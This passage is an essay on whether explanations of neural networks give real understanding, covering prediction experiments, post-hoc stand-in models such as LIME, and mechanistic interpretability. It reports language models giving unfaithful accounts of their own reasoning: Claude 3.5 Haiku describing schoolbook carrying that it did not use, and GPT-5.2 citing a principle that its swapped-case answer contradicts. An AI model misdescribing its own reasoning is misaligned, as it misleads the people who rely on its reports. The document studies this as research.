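The argument about prediction doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. A printed table of all 3,481 sums gives the same answers as either network but contains no circles. Researchers who test explanations often assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and the table is also a counterexample to this assumption. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds a practical problem with the assumption for language models, which may answer the same question differently on different runs.

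Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering a value during a delay. Networks that did equally well could differ greatly in their internal activity and behave differently on sequences twice as long as those in training. This helps the defender of prediction, because it suggests that hidden differences between real networks often lead to different outputs on some inputs. But comparing weights is a poor way to find such differences, because on harder tasks the networks' activity became more alike while their weights became less alike.

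### What a perfect predictor would lack

Suppose someone could predict every output of a network under every change to its input and inner workings. For example, they could say which sums it would get wrong if a circle disappeared or a weight doubled. It is hard to see what this person would still not understand about the network.

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) makes a related argument about trust, that people should try to understand how a model behaves instead of how it works. Shen holds that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that insight into its workings is neither. Doctors, for example, trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen grants that such insight can reduce the amount of testing needed and can help when people haven't specified what they want from a model. This is a reasonable account of trust, but a doctor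 can rightly trust the machine without understanding it well enough to know what would happen if one of its parts failed.

The perfect predictor does know that. The remaining doubt is about where its predictions come from. Imagine a book that lists a network's answers for every input and every possible change to its weights. Its owner could look up any answer without knowing about the circles, so owning the book isn't the same as understanding the network. But the book would make the network much easier to understand, because the owner could discover the circles by looking up what happens when one part at a time is removed and noticing that the errors fall on nearly opposite numbers.

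No real person has such a book. A network with only 50 removable parts can lose them in more than a quadrillion combinations, far too many to memorise. Someone who correctly predicts the results for a random selection of these combinations must have some general grasp of how the parts work together. Broad success at prediction is therefore strong evidence of understanding, even if it isn't the same thing. Páez's proposal to test understanding by success in use relies on this connection.

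Anyone who can add can predict the pizza network's answers to ordinary sums, so a better test of understanding would be to ask which sums will fail if only one circle remains, and what other arrangement of the numbers would prevent those failures. Someone who has memorised a list of past failures may answer the first question for the circles on the list, but would be in the record-keeper's position with a new circle.

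### Testing people with and without explanations

Most experiments test only whether an explanation helps people predict a model better than they otherwise would. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared explanation methods in this way. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) follows their set-up, in which people predict a model's outputs first without explanations and then with them. The gain is the accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without. If the same people do both parts, some of the gain may come from practice.

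People may misread a model even when they can see all of it. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, describe a study by Bell and colleagues in which people looked at a picture of a decision tree and named its most important feature. They tended to choose the feature in the first question, which is not always the most important. For example, the first question might be about age, but if only people with debts are refused in both branches, age makes no difference.

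Knowledge of the subject can also be mistaken for knowledge of the model. People who forecast demand for rental bikes with a model's help may be accurate just because they know that few people cycle in heavy rain. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) therefore measures understanding of the model separately from forecast accuracy. Participants choose among five statements about how the model treats particular conditions, and among six ranges in which it might make a large error. Someone who guessed would be right about 20 per cent of the time on the statements and 17 per cent on the ranges.

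In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactual explanations significantly improved people's understanding of a model when they gave a range of values, but not when they gave a single value, such as the exact income that would have changed a decision. A range is more informative because it shows how far a value can move without changing the decision again. Even so, people who saw the explanations could not necessarily reproduce the AI's decisions.

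### Language models that explain their own answers

*Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well a language model's explanation of an answer lets an observer predict its answers to changed questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation for why dolphins swim is that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to answer that starfish swim too.

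Hong and Roth tested whether explanations helped 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Each person saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, such as one about a sports car instead of a car. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them. With 100 questions of each of seven types, the difference is about 14 correct predictions in 700, too few to rule out chance. The change ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6, depending on the type of question.

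The participants' comments suggest why the gain was so small. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. It helped little when the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, and a persuasive detail sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

Language models gain more from such explanations than these people did. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 models that made decisions about descriptions of patients, employees and other cases. Five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted these decisions on 7,000 similar cases, most of which differed from the originals in one or two features. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Since a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, the researchers also calculated

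normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, the normalised gain is 25 per cent, because they have removed a quarter of the errors. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Randomness in the models' answers limits the gain any explanation could achieve. One model had a gain of 35.6 per cent, out of a possible 77.8 per cent.

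Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the vehicle continue and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the vehicle swerve. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the vehicle continue again. A false explanation can therefore make predictions worse, whether or not an explanation must be true to give understanding.

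When a model's explanations make its answers easier to predict, it is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning about that particular model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had a language model predict how three others would answer questions about short texts. Step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards raised it by about 3 to 4. But one model's reasoning also helped to predict the others. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2.

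So about three quarters of that gain came from information that also applied to other models. For example, the reasoning may point out that the text never mentions the person in the question. This helps to predict any competent model, just as knowing how to add helps to predict any network that adds correctly. Such information is about the task, and only the remaining quarter or so of the gain is evidence of anything specific to Llama.

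Mayne and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference. When they replaced models' explanations with ones from models of other families that had given the same answer, the normalised gain for the GPT-5 models fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. This is plausible, but the other models' explanations still provided most of the gain.

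*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested predictions about behaviour whose cause nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma misread a line of code that produced random numbers from 2 to 11, saying in 26 of 30 attempts that the highest possible number was 9. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

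The researchers then tested whether three tools that read a network's internal activity would help another AI system predict the effects of such edits, and none did. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the resulting behaviour but hardly ever linked them. In cases where the feature caused the behaviour, one tool's output identified this link only 0.6 per cent of the time. A list of a network's internal activity can therefore omit the connections a person needs to predict the effects of changes.

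Despite this result, knowledge of a network's workings may still be useful for prediction. The missing connections might be in the weights, or the tools might have failed to find them. The researchers also did not let the predictor run the edited prompts, because that would have given it the answer. Outside an experiment, people can often run them, and they may then know what an edit does without knowing why.

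Results with AI predictors are also weak evidence about human predictors. In Hong and Roth's experiment with GPT-4, a language model's predictions matched people's in only about 60 per cent of cases, while guessing would have matched them in about half.

### Feeling that one understands

Among the people who predicted GPT-4's behavior, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 after they read explanations, while accuracy rose by 2 points. This suggests that an explanation can make a model seem more predictable than it is.

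Psychologists call a similar effect the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In the original experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. Their ratings fell afterwards. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

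People can also overestimate how well they understand AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants felt that they understood a model after reading explanations, but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), having to apply their understanding made people rate it lower. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that easy access to AI answers could strengthen the illusion of understanding, because people may mistake what they can look up for what they know.

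Ratings and tests can even rank explanations in opposite orders. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people found a description of the model itself easier to understand than Shapley explanations, which show how much each input contributed to a result. But those who received Shapley explanations did better on the test of understanding.

For this reason, ratings alone are weak evidence that an explanation works. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026), adding AI-written text to charts about a model's decisions raised people's trust and sense of understanding, with the middle half of their ratings moving from 3–4 to 4–5. These ratings don't measure whether anyone got better at predicting the model.

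People are not always overconfident, though. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people understood the stated content of the explanations they found easy. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, the illusion of understanding appeared for a human pharmacy service but not for an AI one. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the human service fell from 5.65 before the explanation stage to 4.51 after it, while their ratings for the AI service hardly changed from 3.30. They had less confidence to lose in the AI case because they had never thought they understood that service very well.

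### Results that would count against each view

The experiments with language models test whether people can predict how a model's output changes when its input changes. They can show that an explanation is useless or misleading for making these predictions, but a person may score well because they know the task. No score shows whether they could predict the effect of a change inside the model. The clock and pizza networks would allow a more decisive experiment, because they are small and researchers can remove their circles one at a time.

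Two groups could study pizza networks with a single circle until both predicted the networks' errors equally well. One group would see only long lists of correct and incorrect sums, while the other would also learn about midpoints. Both would then try to predict the errors of networks with unfamiliar circles and propose changes to correct those errors. If the first group did much worse, this would show that accurately predicting familiar cases does not amount to understanding.

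If the first group did just as well on many such tasks, this would count against the view that understanding requires more than prediction. Defenders of the view could reply that the group had worked out the role of the midpoints from the lists. Interviewers could check this by asking people how they chose their answers. The strongest evidence against the view would be a group that could predict the effects of new changes and repair the networks without any idea, even a rough or unspoken one, of how the networks produced their answers.

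## Must an explanation be true of the model's inner workings?

A bank that cannot explain its neural network may train a small decision tree to imitate it and show the tree to applicants. The tree may predict the network's decisions very well, but it reaches them differently, so the explanation could be true of the network's outputs without being true of the steps that lead to them. Philosophers call an account of explanation or understanding *factive* if it requires truth. Strevens would deny that anyone understands a refusal through an incorrect explanation, while Páez would accept an inaccurate one that works well enough in use.

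### The charge of rationalisation

Critics regard *post-hoc* explanations, which a separate method produces for a finished model, as rationalisations. A person rationalises in this way when they take a job for the salary but later say, sincerely, that they took it for the interesting work. Boris Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, say that people gain only "ersatz understanding" from these explanations.

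The best-known critic, Rudin (2018), argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because people could use a perfectly matching explanation model instead of the original. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither model.

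This conclusion is premature, because a bank can run both models on every application, see where their decisions differ, and withhold the explanation in those cases. Cases where the decisions match are more troublesome, because the models may have reached them for different reasons.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race contributed to the fit even after accounting for age and criminal record. ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that the COMPAS formula does not seem to be linear, so the program may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal record.

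Suppose, for example, that a program's scores depend only on age, falling steeply between 18 and 25 and hardly at all afterwards. A straight line fitted to these scores will be too low for the youngest people. If one racial group has a larger share of very young people than another, a linear model can improve its fit by adding points for that group, even though the program doesn't use race. The linear model would then predict the scores well, but a judge who relied on it to explain them would wrongly conclude that they depend partly on race.

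The example counts less against LIME, which varies a network's inputs and records how the output changes. If race is not an input, LIME cannot vary it. ProPublica could not experiment this way, because COMPAS is proprietary and the journalists had to work from existing scores.

An explanation can also be true but reveal too little. Rudin describes two saliency maps of the same picture, one explaining why it might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute. The maps highlight almost the same parts of the picture. Both may be right about which parts the network uses, but they do not show how it uses them.

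Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly. Three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. The rules are their own explanation, so the explanation is true of the model. This is the best solution where it works. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, agrees that people should prefer such models when they perform as well as opaque ones, and recent results suggest that they can for data in tables. But a simple model that predicts less well than a network captures less of the truth about the world.

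### Idealised models in science

Fleisher accepts that stand-in models compute something different from the original and sometimes give different answers. But Fleisher argues that they can still give people significant understanding, since many scientific models have the same two faults.

One of them is the ideal gas law,

*PV* = *nRT*

which relates the pressure *P* and volume *V* of a gas to its amount *n* and temperature *T*, with *R* as a constant. The model behind it treats molecules as tiny elastic balls that do not attract each other. No such molecules exist, and the law's predictions are only approximate, yet students who learn it understand gases better than they did before.

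A more extreme case concerns vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to other bats that have failed to find food. Gerald Wilkinson used a repeated game to explain how this habit could have evolved. In the game, helping those who help in return benefits the helper in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. It leaves out the effect of chance on which traits spread in real populations, because including it would hide the pattern that interests biologists.

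Strevens defends the gas model on the stricter ground that the forces it omits make no difference to the behaviour it explains. That defence does not cover the bat model or LIME, because both omit things that do make a difference. LIME's weighted sum, for instance, ignores most of the ways a network's inputs interact. Fleisher's reply therefore depends on the more permissive view that a model may distort real causes to isolate one causal pattern.

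Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME as in these models. Its linear formula is simple enough to work out on paper. It greys out parts of an image to show that they made no important difference. It also concentrates on small changes, which are usually the most useful to know about. It helps a loan applicant more to learn that a slightly higher income would get them the loan than to learn what a tenfold increase in their debts would do.

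### What corresponds to the limits of the gas law

Physicists know when the ideal gas law fails. The van der Waals equation corrects it with one term for the attraction between molecules and another for the space they take up:

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law and the corrected equation both give a pressure of about 1 bar, and their results are within half a per cent of each other. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the corrected equation about 40. Physicists can also explain the discrepancy by the stronger attraction between molecules when they are crowded together.

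LIME has a partial equivalent. It can measure how often its linear model agrees with the network on cases similar to the one being explained, and Fleisher notes that it warns users when it cannot find a reasonably faithful model. But whoever sets up LIME decides which cases count as similar, whereas nobody chose the density at which the gas law becomes inaccurate for carbon dioxide.

Suppose a network refuses loan applicants whose debts exceed half their income, but ignores debts for anyone earning more than £60,000. For an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £16,000, LIME may correctly list debt as the deciding factor. A loan officer who applied the same list to someone earning £70,000 would be wrong, and the list would not show the £60,000 boundary.

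The bank could find this boundary by running the network on many incomes. But a network may have hundreds of inputs, and the boundary for each may depend on all the others. The van der Waals equation predicts where such boundaries lie for gases, but no general theory does this for networks.

Existing methods also give inconsistent results. Fleisher cites work by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues in which explanation methods often disagreed. For example, LIME may rank one feature as the most important for a decision, while SHAP, which calculates Shapley values, ranks another first. According to Páez, LIME's results can also change from one run to the next because it samples randomly. Fleisher admits that successful uses may be rare at present, and claims only that they are possible in principle.

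A stand-in can help people understand a decision if tests confirm that it captures a real causal pattern and its users know where that pattern stops holding. The analogy with gases gives no reason to think that a particular list of features from LIME meets either condition.

### "True enough"

Páez agrees with Rudin that stand-in models are always false, but thinks they can still give understanding if they are "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. To be true enough, a stand-in has to resemble the network in the functions that matter to its user. A scientist may need a detailed map of causes, while for other purposes a small decision tree may be enough, even if it contains some misleading correlations.

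As an example, Páez cites short lists of if-then rules that Benjamin Letham and colleagues developed to predict strokes. The lists performed about as well as one much more complex method and not much worse than two others. However, the researchers trained them on patients' data rather than fitting them to a network, so the lists support Rudin's case for simple models better than Páez's case for stand-ins.

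Räz thinks that an explanation must be both based on fact and understandable to people, and that these requirements conflict. The complete history of an output, including the training data and every training step, would be true but far too long to take in. Simplifying it usually makes it less true. Räz asks that people at least label their idealisations, and warns that others often drop these labels when they reuse an explanation.

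The condition is especially important outside science. A physicist knows that real molecules attract each other, but an applicant who sees a zero beside "length of employment" may reasonably conclude that it never matters. But Räz points out that telling laypeople about every simplification would overwhelm them again. An expert could explain only the simplifications that matter for a particular person's goals, though this would take more work than giving everyone the same sketch.

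Good labels also narrow the dispute about truth. If a bank's network refuses any applicant who started work yesterday, "Length of employment does not matter" is false of that network. "Six more months in your job would not have changed this decision" may still be true, and the bank can check it. Even someone who insists that explanations be true can accept the second statement, although it does not describe the network's inner steps. That statement may be all an applicant needs, but an engineer who wants to predict how the network will behave in untested conditions usually needs more.

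For the engineer, a stand-in fitted only to outputs is at best a how-possibly explanation of the network's decisions. Räz uses this term for some theoretical work on deep learning, in which mathematicians study very simple linear networks to learn why training rarely gets stuck at poor solutions. They understand why training succeeds in these simple networks, but do not know how far the same reasons apply to the networks people use.

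### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and its *activations*, the values its units take for a given input. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published one such study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of its examples is the sum 36 + 59.

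The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, used two pathways at once. One estimated the sum, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together these are enough to find the answer, since only one number between, for example, 88 and 97 ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

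The school method of carrying is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95, and someone who believed the model used it would correctly predict the model's answers to similar sums. But they would mispredict the effects of changes inside the model. If researchers disabled the pathway for the last digit, we would expect answers of about the right size with the wrong final digit, and the school method gives no reason to expect this. The model presumably learned to describe arithmetic from people's explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately.

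The study also relied on a stand-in, a second network that the researchers trained to imitate parts of the original model. Its units, called *features*, respond to one recognisable thing more often than the original's units do. Unlike the bank's decision tree, this stand-in has to match the model's internal activity as well as its outputs. The researchers checked the pathways it revealed by changing activations in the original model.

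They reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, put the figure at about 35 per cent. Either way, the method failed for most prompts, so its successes may not be typical of how the model works. It also works poorly on long prompts and leaves part of the model's activity as unexplained error, which researchers call "dark matter".

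### Conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that a valid explanation of this kind must be

- *model-level*: about the network itself rather than a whole product with search tools and instructions
- *ontic*: about things that really exist, as far as anyone knows
- *causal-mechanistic*: a chain of causes without gaps
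- *falsifiable*: open to evidence that would show it to be wrong

"Metals expand when heated" fails the third condition as an explanation of why a rod got longer, because it only states a law. An account of how heated atoms vibrate more and move further apart would meet the condition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Claude's account of its addition is behaviourally faithful when Claude gets the sum right, but not explanatorily faithful.

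The second condition raises the question of when a pattern of activations represents something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. In the network that used snow to identify wolves, a pattern would represent snow if it carried information about whether a picture contained snow, if removing that information made the network worse at its task, and if inserting the pattern while the network processed a picture of a husky on grass made it respond as though there were snow.

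Being true of the model's inner workings is not enough to make an explanation good. A complete record of the network's calculation for one input is faithful at every step, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi find it neither concise nor illuminating. They want a shorter explanation, and accept that the right amount of detail depends on what the explanation is for. Guaranteeing that a critical system is safe may require a much more precise explanation than roughly steering it.

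### Whether there is only one true explanation

Several explanations may remain possible even after a careful study of a network's activations. Researchers usually either propose an algorithm and try to match it to the network, or first look for a *circuit*, a small set of parts responsible for some behaviour, and then interpret it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that neither strategy leads to a unique answer, because one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms.

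A network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, shows how a circuit can fit more than one algorithm. Each input is 1 if a switch is on and 0 if it is off. The network has two units and adds their values, where *f* turns negative numbers into zero as before:

output = *f*(*x* − *y*) + *f*(*y* − *x*)

One researcher may say that the first unit detects "*x* on, *y* off", that the second detects the reverse, and that the network therefore outputs whether exactly one switch is on. Another may say that the network calculates the size of the difference between two numbers. Both descriptions match every activation for all four on/off inputs. Their predictions differ only for other inputs, such as 3 and 1, where the second description correctly predicts an output of 2 and the first predicts nothing.

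Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless hold that each network has a unique ideal explanation. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for believing scientific theories, that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. Similarly, it would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation predicted a network's activations at every layer and survived experiments on them, yet was quite wrong.

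This is a good reason to think that such an explanation captures something real, but it doesn't show that only one explanation can. Both descriptions of the switches work equally well on the inputs the network was built for, so the ambiguity may be harmless there. It matters when people use an explanation to predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs.

Sun and Toneva investigate a question that researchers can answer without choosing a description, which is whether two networks share an interpretation. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test for this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If *p* is the share of comparisons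 in which its own variant is closer, the score is

1 − |2*p* − 1|

If the networks work in the same way, each variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

The researchers first tried this on networks whose methods they already knew. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers devised four methods based on sorting and two based on counting, and made 100 networks for each method, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks with the same method scored high. Different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting methods. The test could therefore distinguish between networks whose outputs were nearly the same.

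They also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters matched one with 2.8 billion.

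This suggests that a small network could be a better stand-in than a decision tree. If it does a task in the same way as a large network, researchers can apply an explanation of the small one to both, which would answer the charge of rationalisation for that task. They would still have to explain the small network and know which parts of each model are irrelevant. For the sentences about John and Mary, that knowledge came from the earlier circuit studies.

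### Doubts about looking inside

Pafla and colleagues argue that looking inside language models rarely gives people what they want from an explanation. Tracing a model's computation takes a great deal of expert work, and the results depend on human categories. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's researchers found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. To make the path readable, they had to group features by hand under labels such as "Texas". Pafla and colleagues warn that researchers may impose their own concepts on a model and then mistake them for discoveries.

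Experiments on the model provide some protection against this. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the activity of the "Texas" features with that of "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would not have had this effect if the labels existed only in the researchers' minds. But the experiment doesn't show that "Texas" is exactly the right label, since the same features may respond to things that nobody tested.

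Pafla and colleagues also hold that people understand a system through what they can do with it. They imagine a clinic that scores patients with chest pain. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised level of the protein troponin adds 1, and an age over 65 adds 0.5, while a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points see a specialist the same day. When a test result takes a patient from 1.5 to 2.5, the nurse can say exactly why the decision changed. A chatbot given the same facts says the decision "depends on the overall picture", and a diagram of the chatbot's features would not help the nurse much.

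Pafla and colleagues are right about what the nurse needs. But the score explains the decision only because the clinic uses it to decide. If a hidden network made the decisions and the staff saw a score fitted to its outputs, the nurse could give equally clear reasons that might be false. An explanation that is easy to use therefore still needs to be true. Pafla and colleagues limit their claim to open-ended chatbots in everyday use, and accept that methods for looking inside a system can help experts find faults.

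They also consider the objection that a chatbot could explain itself well if it had more information about the situation. They answer that information helps only if it lets the system take part in the activity and respond to the consequences. This plausibly describes what makes someone good at explaining things to others, but it leaves open whether their explanations are true.

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) doubts that complete explanations are possible. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears, or a rabbit in a certain position. Demichelis thinks a network learning from labelled pictures has the same problem, so it can learn that "wolf" means snow. On this view, people who try to state the network's rules can offer only partial interpretations.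 Demichelis adds that an explanation must be simpler than the model to be useful, just as a map must be smaller than the country.

The comparison with maps shows that explanations must leave things out, but leaving things out doesn't make them false. A street map without trees can be entirely accurate about the streets. Researchers also have more evidence than Quine's linguist, because they can remove the snow from a picture or change the network's activations and see what happens. Such experiments rule out many interpretations, but Demichelis is probably right that some ambiguity will remain, as it does in human languages, which people still use to explain things.

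More seriously, networks may use concepts that people cannot learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts" and admit that mechanistic interpretability depends on there being few important ones. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and offer no argument that it is true. If it is false for some network, there may be a correct explanation of its workings that no one can understand. People will then have to rely on a simplified explanation and whatever they can find out about where it fails.
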